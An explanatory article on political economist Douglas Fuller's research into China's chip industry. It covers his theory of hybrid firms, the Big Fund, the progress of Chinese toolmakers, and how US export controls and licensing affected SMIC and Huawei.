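# Douglas Fuller on China's chip industry and semiconductor export controls

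## Who is Douglas Fuller, and how does he explain China's uneven technological progress?

Douglas B. Fuller is a political economist who studies Chinese technology firms, the Chinese state's efforts to promote them, and American controls on the sale of chips and chipmaking machines to China. He has a master's degree in East Asian studies from Berkeley and a doctorate in political science from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He then taught at American University in Washington, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, King's College London, Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and City University of Hong Kong, and he is now an associate professor at Copenhagen Business School. Since 2023 he has sat on the IC50 Committee, which brings Chinese and foreign chip executives together once a year, according to his Copenhagen Business School staff page, *Douglas Fuller*.

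Reporters tend to call Fuller when Chinese chips make news, as they did in 2023 after Huawei put an advanced Chinese-made processor into a phone despite American sanctions. He can draw on 323 interviews with managers, officials and investors that he held for his doctoral dissertation, *Creating Ladders out of Chains* (2005). Most took place in Beijing, Shanghai and the southern province of Guangdong, and he did all but 28 of them alone. Before the interviews, he had worked with two MIT electrical engineers, Tayo Akinwande and Charles Sodini, on a way to tell demanding technical work from routine work.

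### How companies make chips

Engineers first design a circuit on a computer. A factory, or fab, then builds the circuit in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and another plant cuts up the wafer, packages the chips and tests them. Packaging and testing earn the least. *Semiconductor Industry Development in Taiwan and the Philippines* (2026) recounts how the Philippines has stayed in packaging and testing while Taiwan moved into design and fabrication. Some companies do every step themselves, while others specialize, as when Nvidia designs chips and the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes them.

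The industry ranks fabs by node, a figure in nanometres (nm) that once described the smallest features on a chip and now mostly labels a generation of manufacturing processes. Smaller numbers indicate newer processes. Fuller's early work uses microns (0.13 micron equals 130 nm).

Chipmaking depends on design software and manufacturing equipment. Designers need the software because nobody can lay out billions of transistors by hand, and fabs can't make chips without the equipment. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the software market. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASML of the Netherlands dominate the equipment market, and only ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that the most advanced nodes need. China depends on foreign suppliers for both software and equipment, which is why Washington can use export controls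 to restrict its access.

### The argument of *Paper Tigers, Hidden Dragons*

In *Paper Tigers, Hidden Dragons*, Fuller (2016) asks how China produced a number of lively high-tech firms despite a wasteful financial system and state-owned companies that destroyed the value of their own assets. He explains this by sorting companies into four types, based on who finances them and where their managers want to do their technical work, an approach he first worked out in his dissertation.

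| Type of firm | Finance | Commitment to technical work in China | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected domestic | Little or none | Strong, but unaffordable | Low |
| Favoured domestic | Generous state loans and orders, little monitoring | Strong on paper, dulled by easy money | Low |
| Multinational | Foreign, with a real risk of failure | Weak | Low to moderate |
| Hybrid | Foreign, with a real risk of failure | Strong | High |

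Learning a new technology costs money and may fail, and the neglected firms are private companies that cannot take that risk because they cannot borrow from the state banks. But not every private company is neglected. Fuller counts the computer maker Lenovo among the favoured firms because it had the state's backing, even though it was legally private.

Fuller argues that generous finance makes firms worse. When somebody else will cover a firm's losses, which economists call a soft budget constraint, the firm grows lax because it expects to survive anyway. Fuller accepts that such firms sometimes gamble on difficult projects because they have nothing to lose, but he says they do them badly. In state-owned companies, the managers are also officials, whose superiors judge them partly by the firm's size and apparent modernity, so they buy impressive machines and neglect training. Fuller cites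 Wu Renhong's estimate that Chinese state firms spent one dollar on learning to use a technology for every ten they spent on buying it. Japanese and Korean firms had done the reverse. Government purchases do further damage because they let a company rely on the skills it already has. Fuller saw even good firms go from "upgrading champs to procurement chumps" in this way, including a few foreign ones.

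Multinationals avoid these problems. Their lenders and shareholders expect a return, so they must keep their technology current, but they don't have to do it in China. Hybrids are also financed from abroad, but their ethnic Chinese managers, often from Taiwan or returning from Silicon Valley, make China the centre of the business. Fuller attributes this choice to the managers' knowledge of the country and their feelings about it, though he concedes that many ethnic Chinese entrepreneurs don't make the same choice.

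The weakest part of the theory is its definition of a hybrid. Fuller identifies hybrids by how the firm describes itself, by the ethnicity of its owners and managers, and by how much of its operation is in China. A company that keeps most of its operation in China will almost inevitably train more Chinese engineers than one that does not, so the advantage he finds for hybrids over multinationals follows partly from his definition rather than from evidence. Comparing hybrids with domestic firms is a better test of his claim about finance, because domestic firms operate in China just as much.

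### One chip firm, worked through

Fuller measured a firm's contribution by how many workers and suppliers had gained new skills from it, and how advanced those skills were. By that standard, a modern fab contributes little if foreigners keep the knowledge of how to run it. Because companies boast, he asked chip designers about the foundries they used, suppliers about their customers, and venture capitalists about firms they had inspected before investing. This cross-checking is a strength of the work, but his sample leaned towards outsiders, with 152 interviews in foreign businesses and 80 in domestic ones, and some of the people who criticized Chinese firms competed with them.

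Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the Shanghai foundry that became China's leading chipmaker, is his best example. The state had already made its own attempt in the late 1990s, when the central government and the city of Shanghai created the Huahong Group. Huahong put $500 million into a joint venture with Japan's NEC, which contributed $200 million. The whole project cost about $1.25 billion, which Fuller estimates was three times what Taiwan had spent to start its chip industry. It was meant to produce Chinese intellectual property, a national champion and a corps of trained specialists. Officials at China's science ministry concluded in an internal report that it had achieved none of these aims, although they gave it some credit for training. Fuller's interviews suggested that even this was generous, because NEC had taught each Chinese engineer a narrow task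 and kept knowledge of the whole process in Japanese hands. When a prospective customer asked in 2003 about the 0.35-micron process, which was old by then, he learned that he would have to take his questions to Japan.

SMIC started in April 2000 with foreign capital and a core of experienced Taiwanese engineers. It licensed technology from established chipmakers, including Toshiba and Singapore's Chartered, and began production within two years. Fuller estimated that its 0.13-micron process was about one year behind the world's leaders, compared with 19 years for China in 1995. Revenue rose from $50 million in 2002 to $365 million in 2003. By August 2002 the firm employed 700 to 800 local engineers and some 470 from Taiwan, and each veteran was supposed to train two juniors. SMIC had good reason to train local engineers because they were cheaper and the firm had no base outside China. Two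 Taiwanese scholars told Fuller in 2003 that SMIC would lose its team if it failed to list its shares within a year. It listed in New York and Hong Kong in March 2004.

SMIC differed from Huahong's joint venture in many ways besides finance, including the people, the partners and the year each began. A smaller case is closer to a controlled comparison. Huajing, a state champion in the city of Wuxi, had failed for years to run its fab as a business. In 1998 CSMC, a hybrid with Taiwanese and Hong Kong managers, took over the plant, filled it with orders and taught the staff the foundry trade. The technology was ten years old, but the same engineers got better results under the new management.

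Huawei is harder to fit into Fuller's categories. He interviewed most of the major Taiwanese companies that supplied hardware to Chinese computer and telecoms firms, and they agreed that their customers, except Huawei, lacked technical skill. He describes Huawei and its smaller rival ZTE as Chinese equipment vendors that took business in the 1990s from Shanghai Bell, an older state-owned supplier. Neither is a hybrid, because a hybrid must begin as a foreign-invested company. Fuller calls his verdict on domestic firms a matter of probability, so one exception does not disprove it, but Huawei became a very large one.

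### Why hybrids need a divided industry

Hybrids start small, and a small firm cannot build a whole industry around itself. In *Building Ladders out of Chains*, an article that grew out of the dissertation, Fuller (2013) therefore argues that hybrids can succeed only in some sectors. They do best where many specialised companies divide up production. SMIC, for example, only had to fabricate chips for customers who designed them and found buyers for the finished electronics. Hybrids also do best where success depends on technology, and where products and know-how go out of date quickly, which reduces the lead of established firms. Fuller compares patent records and finds that hybrids outperform other firms in general, and by a wider margin in sectors with these features.

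Patents are an unreliable measure of innovation in China, as Fuller's book explains. The government planned to raise filings from 1.2 million in 2010 to 2 million by 2015 and reached that goal in 2012, helped by some 150 local targets and more than 10 billion yuan in rewards to small and medium-sized companies. Tylecote's (2017) review of the book, also titled *Paper Tigers, Hidden Dragons*, recounts the episode. These incentives should have raised domestic firms' patent counts, so hybrid firms' lead despite them carries some weight, though it does not show whether the inventions were worth much.

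### What Taiwan did differently

Fuller had studied Taiwan before he turned to the mainland, and much of his view of China comes from there. In *Playing the China Card* (2016), a chapter on the industry up to 2000, he writes that Taiwanese chip companies succeeded by splitting up a chain of production that older chipmakers kept in-house. TSMC and its rival UMC, for example, only fabricated chips. In *Leading, Following or Cooked Goose* (2003), Fuller, Akinwande and Sodini tested the idea on logic chips, memory chips and flat screens. Taiwan did well where firms could divide up the work, volumes were large, manufacturing skill mattered, and nobody had to invest huge sums and wait years for a return. Logic chips met those conditions, but memory struggled because it required a scale that Taiwan's economy of smaller firms could not easily support.

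In *Leading, Following, or Cooked Goose* (2015), a later version of the study, Fuller, Akinwande and Sodini argue that Taiwan's success in logic chips required state training of engineers, state investment in the main ventures, and engineers who returned from the United States. According to Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan’s Chip Dominance*, the government's research institute, ITRI, set up UMC in 1980 by giving it a working demonstration plant, the instructions and key engineers, and five years later UMC was the most profitable company in Taiwan. Fuller's criticism of Chinese policy therefore doesn't extend to all state funding. Taiwan's officials funded people who knew the business, whereas Huahong's managers were mostly former government officials. China's science ministry complained about this in its own report, but recommended more government orders as the remedy.

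Taiwan's foreign ties also worked differently from China's. In *Globalization for Nation Building* (2002), Fuller describes Taiwan's foundries and their foreign customers as equals, since each side held technology that the other needed. He contrasts the foundries with Taiwan's computer makers, whom the big brands could replace. In *Globalization for Nation-building* (2007), he argues that Taiwan used foreign ties to strengthen its own firms but gave up the ambition of controlling the most advanced technology outright. Beijing wanted that control from the start but gained very little of it in the NEC venture.

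Fuller points to Philips, the Dutch electronics company, which took part in ventures in both Taiwan and China in the late 1980s. In Taiwan, it supplied technology to TSMC and left the firm free to serve any customer. Its Shanghai venture, later called ASMC, was still selling about 85% of its output to Philips in 1995 and never became a competitive foundry. Since both ventures had the same foreign partner, the difference in results must be due mostly to conditions in China rather than to the partner. The hybrids later brought the Taiwanese model to China, including the stock bonuses that kept engineers from leaving.

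### The reviews, and the thesis today

Tylecote, an economist at the University of Sheffield, accepted most of Fuller's diagnosis. He was persuaded that officials who hand out money and contracts lack the knowledge to do it well, and that people lower down exploit them. He also thought Fuller had made a strong case that hybrids were better managed than state-controlled firms and built up real skills in chips. Another review, also titled *Paper Tigers, Hidden Dragons*, welcomed the wider claim that a developing country can borrow foreign financial institutions when its own are weak. Coplin (2018), a sociologist at Yale, and Qian (2020), at the Australian National University, also reviewed the book.

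Tylecote's main objection was that even a hybrid that does everything right technically will go under, or the state will take it over, if it earns too little. He observed that most of Fuller's chip hybrids seemed to have met one of these fates. This is a serious problem for a theory that relies so heavily on foreign financial discipline, because that discipline can make a firm efficient but can also force it to close before it benefits from what it has learned.

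Li and Lazonick explain the same decades differently. They agree that Chinese companies learned a great deal from joint ventures, foreign supply chains and returning engineers. But they treat this as a first stage, after which Chinese firms went on to innovate and compete abroad, and they include chip fabrication among their examples. Fuller thinks how much a firm learns depends on what type of firm it is, while Li and Lazonick think domestic firms can outgrow the weakness he describes.

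Hybrids always depended on the tolerance of both the Chinese and American governments. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, notes that SMIC, China's most important chipmaker, had an American founder, mostly Taiwanese engineers at the top, and Silicon Valley funding. It quotes Fuller's remark that such firms fit "uncomfortably" with Beijing's nationalist aims. Washington has since become less tolerant too. It now restricts American investment in advanced Chinese chip companies and the work American citizens may do for them, which reduces the capital and talent available to a new company like SMIC. SMIC left the New York exchange in 2019 and sold new shares in Shanghai in 2020.

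Fuller's thesis still explains how SMIC came so close to the frontier in two years, but the route it describes looks mostly closed to the next Chinese chipmaker. Fuller had considered that possibility in 2005, when he sketched three paths for China: fast progress with hybrids, slower progress with multinationals alone, and the slowest with domestic firms alone. Controls and Chinese policy have pushed the industry towards the third path, so his theory implies that progress should have slowed. Huawei is the obvious evidence against him. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank on technology policy, argues that large sums of Chinese state money helped the company do without American suppliers and emerge stronger. But suppliers in Fuller's research had already singled Huawei out twenty years earlier, so its recovery is weaker evidence of what state money does for an ordinary favoured firm.

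Tylecote's review gives another reason for doubt. He pointed out that the hybrids that thrived were internet companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which, unlike the chip hybrids, were protected from foreign competition. China had generally given up such protection, but American export controls have restored some of it. A Chinese company that cannot buy a foreign chip or machine has to try a local one, and its orders give local suppliers the revenue that many of Fuller's hybrids never had.

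## Has state money brought China's chip industry to the frontier?

In 2019, Fuller argued that state money had not brought China's chip industry to the frontier, and he saw little prospect of that changing. His book chapter *Growth, Upgrading and Limited Catch-up in China's Semiconductor Industry* describes an industry that grew fast but earned low returns and improved little in quality. The government paid for technical education and steered investment funds, foreign technology and orders to domestic firms, most of them state-owned. Those firms generally made little technological progress, and only the foreign-financed hybrids advanced much. He thought newer policies were making it harder for the hybrids and for private Chinese companies to expand.

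Fuller objects less to the state's money than to how the state distributes it. He told Kuo (2023), in *The State of China's Semiconductor Industry*, that state support is a "double-edged sword" because officials interfere in the management of firms and allocate capital by measures other than performance. In the same interview, he regretted that American chip companies lack patient capital, which is funding from investors who can wait many years for a return. He thinks China has a great deal of it but uses it much less efficiently than South Korea does.

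Fuller compares Huawei and ZTE to illustrate what he thinks easy money does to a company. On the podcast ChinaEconTalk, he said that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, could have relied on state orders but looked for contracts abroad very early because he wanted the company to compete against the best. ZTE relied on the Chinese market. When it did go abroad, it used subsidized loans from the China Development Bank to sell equipment in African countries where prices were too low to interest the leading foreign firms. Fuller notes in *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits* (2021) that Huawei went on to build a formidable chip-design arm while ZTE's stayed weak. Ren's choice helps to explain why Huawei did better than state-favoured firms usually do, but only in hindsight, since Fuller's theory doesn't predict which founders will turn down easy money.

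Other researchers reached similar conclusions without blaming state ownership. Rho, Lee and Kim (2015), in *Limited Catch-up in China's Semiconductor Industry*, argued that latecomers are at a disadvantage because chip innovations come often and build on earlier ones. Fuller had argued nearly the opposite about hybrids, which he expected to do best where know-how goes out of date quickly. VerWey (2019), in *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy*, predicted that China's plans would fall short because it lacked skilled people and faced intense foreign competition. If either explanation is right, better-run firms would have struggled too.

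### A statistical test of chip policy

In April 2023 Fuller presented a paper that tested China's main chip policies of this century, above all a national programme that began in 2014. According to Georgetown University's *Assessing the Effectiveness of China's Industrial Policy* (2023), he used trade and industry data to check whether the policies had raised investment in equipment, total production, export volumes and the relative price of Chinese chip exports. The first three measure quantity, and relative price is a rough guide to quality because buyers generally pay more for better chips.

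He used two techniques, interrupted time series and difference-in-differences. An interrupted time series follows one quantity, such as chip production, for years before and after a policy begins. The researcher extends the earlier trend forwards and checks whether the actual figures depart from it. However, anything else that happened at about the same time, such as a surge in demand for smartphones, will look like an effect of the policy. Difference-in-differences reduces this problem by adding a comparison group that the policy did not reach. If, for example, production rose by 30% in the targeted group and 20% in the comparison group, the researcher attributes only 10 percentage points to the policy. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same pace.

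Fuller found that the evidence fits the critics' view that Chinese high-tech policy absorbs a lot of capital and raises production without much technological catch-up. Georgetown University published the direction of these results but not their size. Export prices are also an imperfect measure of quality, because they leave out chips that Chinese companies sell at home and include chips from foreign-owned fabs, which account for much of China's capacity according to Fuller's 2021 article.

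Chinese companies supplied 15.1% of the country's chip market in 2014 and 15.7% in 2019, according to IC Insights data in the South China Morning Post, so they grew only about as fast as the market. In *The Power and Pitfalls of Industrial Policy*, Wei used difference-in-differences to study a wider Chinese programme for emerging industries and found clear gains in output and patent counts but much weaker gains in the quality of innovation.

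State interference cannot fully explain China's weak results in chips, because the same state did better in other industries. In *Technology Policy Under Xi Jinping, 2012–2022* (2024), Fuller and Kotz compare three sectors of Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan for advanced industry. They judge policy least successful in chips and closest to a true success in electric vehicles. Naughton and Cheung (2022), in *How Does China's Industrial Policy Support Specific Sectors?*, attribute the success in electric vehicles partly to subsidies and partly to local initiative and the many firms that entered with competing business models. Fuller could take that as support, since the state-favoured chip firms in his account faced little such competition. Rho and colleagues could answer that electric cars were new to everyone, whereas foreign chipmakers had decades of know-how.

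### The Big Fund

The central government funds the 2014 programme mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It has put more than 686 billion yuan into the industry since 2014, according to *Semiconductors*, an overview by MERICS, a Berlin think tank on China. Local governments and private investors have also invested.

The Big Fund's first round came to 138.7 billion yuan, of which 67% went to manufacturing and 17% to chip design, according to TechNode's *China's semiconductor Big Fund executive Ding Wenwu reportedly under investigation* (2022). Equipment and materials got 4.2%, spread over 14 companies, as Fuller points out. China was therefore building fabs that still depended on foreign machines. Washington exploited this dependence after May 2019, when it put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence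 to receive controlled American goods.

The second round, of about 200 billion yuan, began in July 2019 and shifted towards equipment and design software. The fund put 20 times as much into one software company, Giga-da, as it had put into another, Huada Empyrean, in the first round. In August 2020 the government issued State Circular No. 8, in which it promised equipment makers tax breaks that earlier circulars had not offered and called on local governments to prioritise equipment, materials and design software. Fuller argues that the listing of Huawei, two months before the second round began, caused the shift, because American tariffs on Chinese chips and ZTE's near-collapse, both in 2018, had prompted no such push. Two months is a short time to plan a fund of this size, though, so the listing more likely redirected the second round than created it.

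Fuller expected the third round to be modest. In *Tech War or Phony War?* (2023), he describes a plan for $143 billion that the government soon scaled back, although he suspected that the cut might be a feint. He told Kuo that local governments were contributing less, a sign that their debts were starting to affect even this priority, but that the central government would still find the money. The third round raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in May 2024, almost as much as the first two rounds combined, according to Fortune (2024). This was a third of the original plan but the largest round so far. The fund has been slow to pay the money out because corruption scandals have made officials cautious, according to American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026).

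Those scandals reached the top of the fund in July 2022, when Chinese media reported investigations into its head, Ding Wenwu, and a former executive of the company that manages it. One of the companies it had backed, Tsinghua Unigroup, had already failed. Unigroup's chairman, Zhao Weiguo, was nicknamed the "semiconductor madman" for his spending sprees, according to another article in American Affairs. The company ran up more than 200 billion yuan of debt, more than the Big Fund's entire first round. The South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* reports that Unigroup then went through a bankruptcy restructuring and was taken over by new owners.

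Unigroup fits Fuller's account of what happens to firms that expect somebody else to cover their losses. But it had also founded YMTC, now China's leading maker of flash memory, so not all the money was lost. Fuller also said on ChinaEconTalk that Chinese "investment binges" had already wrecked certain markets, and that Washington was worried about a repeat in memory chips.

### How far Chinese toolmakers have come

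A fab builds a chip by repeating three main steps, often hundreds of times for an advanced chip. Deposition adds a thin film of material to the wafer, lithography prints a pattern on it with light, and etching removes unwanted material. Process control machines measure the results and look for defects. In 2018 Chinese suppliers received only 5 to 10% of what chipmakers in China spent on equipment. Chipmakers had good reason to be wary of these suppliers. By one estimate that Fuller cites, a fab would switch to a Chinese machine only if it expected a yield (the share of chips that work) at least 10% better.

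According to figures Fuller used from an unnamed investment bank, Chinese suppliers' share of deposition purchases by Chinese foundries rose from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022. Figures in his 2023 article show that the suppliers' sales depended heavily on the customer.

| Customer | Period | Chinese share of etching purchases | Chinese share of deposition purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
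| YMTC (advanced flash memory) | 2021 | 21% | 10% |
| Huahong (mostly mature chips) | January to October 2022 | 38% | 14% |
| GTA (mature power and analogue chips) | January to October 2022 | 87% | 53% |

Only a year earlier, foreign suppliers had led the etching market at GTA. Fuller concludes that Chinese toolmakers were gaining quickly, but mostly at mature nodes and in steps where mistakes do less damage. AMEC, one of the two main Chinese makers of etching machines, could handle non-critical and semi-critical steps at 28 nm but only non-critical ones at 5 nm. The other, NAURA, had no etching machines for nodes below 28 nm. Advanced chips also need more etching and deposition, so demand for these tools was growing fastest at the advanced nodes, where the Chinese firms were weakest.

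The comparison between customers has two flaws. YMTC's figures are a year older than the others and predate the broad American controls of October 2022. GTA is state-controlled, and Fuller takes its purchases as a sign of how hard the government was pushing local tools. Those purchases are therefore better evidence of what Chinese tools can do in an old process than of how well they would sell in open competition.

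Chinese toolmakers had made little progress in lithography and process control. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) had promised a lithography breakthrough for years without getting a machine into a mass-production fab. In process control, a bad machine directly lowers the yield, so buyers avoid newcomers. KLA, the American leader, also improves its machines with data from the advanced fabs that already use them. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, Goldberg, Juhasz and colleagues (2026) find signs that chipmaking knowledge spreads across borders through customers and suppliers, who can also choose to withhold it. This supports Fuller's view that subsidies cannot replace what a toolmaker learns from leading-edge customers.

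In October 2023, Reuters reported a much more optimistic figure, that Chinese toolmakers had won almost half of all orders in the first eight months of the year. Fuller obtained the original report, from the Chinese investment bank Huatai, and rejected the figure. Huatai had counted machines and ignored their value, so a cheap cleaning tool counted as much as a lithography machine costing many times more. It had also covered few buyers. The data left out the memory maker CXMT, and the only SMIC plant included was one in Shaoxing using very mature technology. Chinese fabs were also importing many expensive foreign machines at the time, so the Chinese share by value would have been far lower.

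Chinese design software was no stronger. The three dominant vendors had about 73% of the world market in 2018. All Chinese vendors together sold $77 million of software in 2019, or 10% of their home market. Even Huada Empyrean's tools covered the whole design process only for some analogue chips. Foundries prepare each new manufacturing process with the leading software companies, and Fuller thinks foundries have little reason to bring in a vendor whose tools are incomplete.

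### Was the waste worth it?

Many analysts accept that China wastes money on chips but doubt that waste alone determines whether the spending works. Naughton and Cheung expected China to get less "bang per buck" but to spend far more. IGCC, a University of California research institute, argues that subsidies along the whole supply chain reinforce one another because buyers get cheaper inputs, their demand justifies more capacity, and costs fall as manufacturers gain experience. *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* (Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau, 2026) describes how Chinese policy matches suppliers with buyers for this purpose. Fuller, by contrast, thinks guaranteed customers make firms complacent.

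CXMT's growth is hard to reconcile with Fuller's 2019 chapter. The company began in 2016 and grew with support from the city of Hefei, without the foreign financial discipline that he thought necessary. China's share of the world memory market rose from 0.6% to 5% in four years, mostly because of CXMT, and MERICS ranks the company fourth in the world by capacity in DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. In 2026 it was preparing to raise 29.5 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange, according to Modern Diplomacy's *ChangXin Memory and the Rise of China's Semiconductor Ecosystem*. It still mainly makes older products. American Affairs expected most of its 2026 output of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need, to be a generation or more behind the best.

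SMIC's record gives Fuller more support. The company had record revenue of $9.3 billion in 2025, according to DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026), but MERICS estimates that it trails TSMC by roughly five years. Fuller estimates that it was about one year behind in its early days as a hybrid. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so state money is not the only cause of the wider gap, but the company has clearly not caught up. Yields on its most advanced chips are also low and uneven because it has to push older lithography machines beyond their intended limits.

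Demand for mature chips has held up better than Fuller feared in 2023, when he thought trade barriers against Chinese electric cars and chips might limit it. China now has about 30% of the world market for these chips, according to a Rhodium Group estimate reported by DW, and Huahong has been running its fabs above their rated capacity. These are signs of real customers, but they don't show whether the factories earn a decent return on the state's investment.

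The biggest disagreement is over tools. American Affairs declares that China is now ascendant in chipmaking equipment and predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese fab will be able to run with half of its tools made in China. Fuller's objection to counting machines applies to this prediction too, since half the tools may account for much less than half the value. But Chinese toolmakers seem to have moved beyond the mature nodes where he found them in 2022. American Affairs reports that their etching, deposition, cleaning and measurement machines now work well with the repeated printing steps that SMIC uses for advanced chips.

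American companies supplied 57% of the etching equipment YMTC bought in 2021, but YMTC has had to work without American tools or servicing since late 2022. AMEC and NAURA were already its main Chinese suppliers of etching machines, so they have probably taken much of that business, along with Japan's Tokyo Electron. In 2023 AMEC claimed in its marketing that it would be able to supply 90% of the etching equipment YMTC needs. Fuller was right to treat this as a sales pitch at the time, but the claim now seems more plausible.

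Lithography is still the main gap. In September 2025 SMIC began testing a Chinese machine that uses deep ultraviolet light, the generation before EUV. The Shanghai start-up Yuliangsheng, not SMEE, built the machine. MERICS warns that a chipmaking machine can take years to go from testing to volume production.

It is harder to tell how much of this progress came from state money. According to American Affairs, much of the credit belongs to American controls, which pushed Chinese fabs to try local tools, and toolmakers should reach the 50% mark even without government support. Meanwhile, the state has increased its control over companies, according to RAND's *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*. The industry has therefore advanced despite the interference that Fuller blamed for holding it back, perhaps because captive customers made up for the harm. Judging state funding by successes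 such as CXMT also ignores the cost of failures such as Unigroup. Naughton and Cheung argue that researchers need data on individual firms to separate the effects of policy from those of China's large and fiercely competitive markets.

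## Have US export controls held back China's chipmaking?

Fuller thinks US export controls have held back China's chipmaking, but less than he once expected. In his view, they have made advanced chipmaking in China slower and more expensive, but Washington weakened them by granting too many licences.

### From one company to a whole industry

The controls began with individual companies. In April 2018 Washington cut ZTE off from American chips for breaking a settlement over its sales to Iran and North Korea, and ZTE nearly collapsed before President Trump, who wanted a trade deal, let it off. Fuller argues that this led American security officials to assume, wrongly, that the Entity List would do the same to Huawei, whose 5G equipment was spreading into foreign networks that the American military might have to use.

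The US government put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, but Huawei could still get chips. The export rules were older than the practice of designing a chip in one country and making it in another, so they covered American software and US-made hardware but not hardware that American companies made abroad. Qualcomm, for example, could design a chip at home, have TSMC make it in Taiwan and legally sell it to Huawei. Huawei did lose Google's app store, and it faced losing American design software when its licences ran out.

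In 2020 Washington closed this gap with the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. The version for Huawei, issued that August, barred foundries anywhere from using American machines to make Huawei's chips without a licence. Huawei placed large orders with TSMC before the rule took full effect in September, and Fuller estimated that its stocks of some chips might last 18 months. In December Washington added SMIC to the Entity List too, though the restrictions applied only to technology for 10 nm and below.

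In March 2021, Fuller thought the Biden administration would at most keep the export controls as they were and more likely loosen them. Instead, in October 2022, the administration restricted the whole Chinese chip industry. The new rules covered equipment for making logic chips (processors) at 16/14 nm or below, DRAM at 18 nm or below, and flash memory with 128 or more layers of storage cells. They also barred American citizens and companies from helping Chinese fabs to pass these limits. China had been one or two generations behind the leaders, and Washington's stated aim was to keep it further behind.

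### The test Fuller set in 2023

Fuller gave his most favourable verdict on the controls in *Export Controls Effectively Constrain China’s Advance in Microchip Production*, a September 2023 brief for the Danish Institute for International Studies. He argued that Washington wanted to raise the cost of advanced chipmaking in China, not prevent it entirely. A Chinese fab that made advanced chips very inefficiently would therefore not prove that the controls had failed.

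Fuller already knew of reports that SMIC had made a 7 nm chip. Every industry expert he asked in China thought SMIC had done it with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by exposing each wafer several times, which gives very low yields. He also thought SMIC would struggle to keep its advanced machines running, because they need servicing at least every six months and the controls had cut that off.

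Just as the brief came out, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. Fuller had set his test before he could have known how the phone would be received, so he did not invent it as an excuse. But the test is hard to fail unless the costs are measured, and he gave no figure for SMIC's yield or cost per chip. Two other claims in the brief soon looked wrong. He had written that governments had closed loopholes in the controls, and he had cited a projection that Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment would fall by about a third in 2023.

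### Loose licensing

By November 2023, Fuller judged that the setbacks to China's advanced chipmaking had been smaller than expected. He called SMIC's work for Huawei "a direct result of loose licensing", because Chinese toolmakers still could not replace critical foreign machines. A month earlier, he had told Kuo that SMIC's advanced fab was "chockablock full of American equipment", and that SMIC was probably breaking the 2020 rule by using that equipment for Huawei.

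A source close to American equipment makers told Fuller that the Commerce Department was approving licences widely, with little regard for its own technical standards. SMIC could not get licences for its advanced fab in Shanghai, so it ordered machines for its older fabs, including some machines that only the Shanghai fab could plausibly use. Other companies, some of them probably SMIC subsidiaries, bought spare parts for it. One of these companies was next to SMIC's Beijing fab.

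Fuller also points to import figures. Sales to China by Applied Materials and Lam Research fell after October 2022 and then surged in the third quarter of 2023. The American rules had been in force for almost a year by then, so the surge isn't explained by the rush to buy Dutch and Japanese machines before those countries' own controls took full effect. But the figures don't show which Chinese fabs got the American machines. Many may have gone to mature-node production, which China was also expanding and Washington had not meant to restrict.

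The treatment of YMTC, a flash memory maker, is better evidence that licensing mattered. The Commerce Department added the company to the Entity List in December 2022, and it needed licences even for older lithography machines. Fuller found that the department was much stricter with YMTC than with SMIC or CXMT, so officials could evidently refuse licences when they wanted to.

Much of this account depends on unnamed sources. Fuller cites interviews on 5 September 2023 for his claims that officials approved licences freely and that industry insiders wrote some standards so that they would not work. Both claims may come from the same person. Reuters offers some support, having reported that American prosecutors were investigating Applied Materials over shipments to SMIC in 2021 and 2022. But that case concerned the older restrictions on SMIC, not the licensing Fuller was criticising.

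The timing also weakens his explanation. According to the DIIS brief, SMIC was already using American companies' machines for processes below 10 nm before October 2022. This was legal as long as the companies made the machines outside the United States, and industry contacts told Fuller that SMIC's came from Southeast Asia. SMIC therefore had at least some of the equipment for its 7 nm process before the year of loose licensing began. The licences may have helped SMIC keep the production line running and expand it, but they can't fully explain how SMIC built the line.

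### How a formula let the best DUV machines through

One of the 2022 standards could not have worked even with strict licensing. A lithography machine's resolution, the smallest detail it can print, follows from this formula:

resolution = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. The factor k1 reflects everything else about the printing process, and engineers try to make it as low as they can. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. The industry calls them immersion machines because they have water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them reach a numerical aperture of 1.35.

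The American rules set the limit at 45 nm, so a machine that could print details of that size or smaller needed a licence. But they also told exporters to assume a k1 of 0.35:

0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50 nm

By this calculation, immersion machines fell outside the controls. They can actually print details as small as 38 nm, which implies a k1 of about 0.27. A k1 of 0.31 in the rules would have been low enough to cover them.

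Fuller takes this point from a pseudonymous article on ChinaTalk, but anyone can check the arithmetic. He notes that the lithography rule fits his interviewee's story about standards written to match no existing machine. The interviewee was talking about etching equipment, though, and an honest mistake would have had the same effect.

In June 2023, the Dutch government chose a better measure, overlay, which is how accurately a machine aligns each exposure with the one before. This accuracy matters because fabs make features smaller than an immersion machine can print in one exposure by splitting the pattern over several, a method called multi-patterning. The Dutch rule covered machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nm or less. It left out ASML's 1980Di, which chipmakers can use for logic chips down to 10 nm and for 18 nm DRAM.

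In October 2023 Washington set its own limit at 2.4 nm. The higher number made the rule stricter because it also covered less accurate machines, including the 1980Di. Washington also claimed authority over foreign lithography machines with any American content; the threshold had been 25%. Fuller thought these rules could hold Chinese logic chips at 14 nm if they were enforced.

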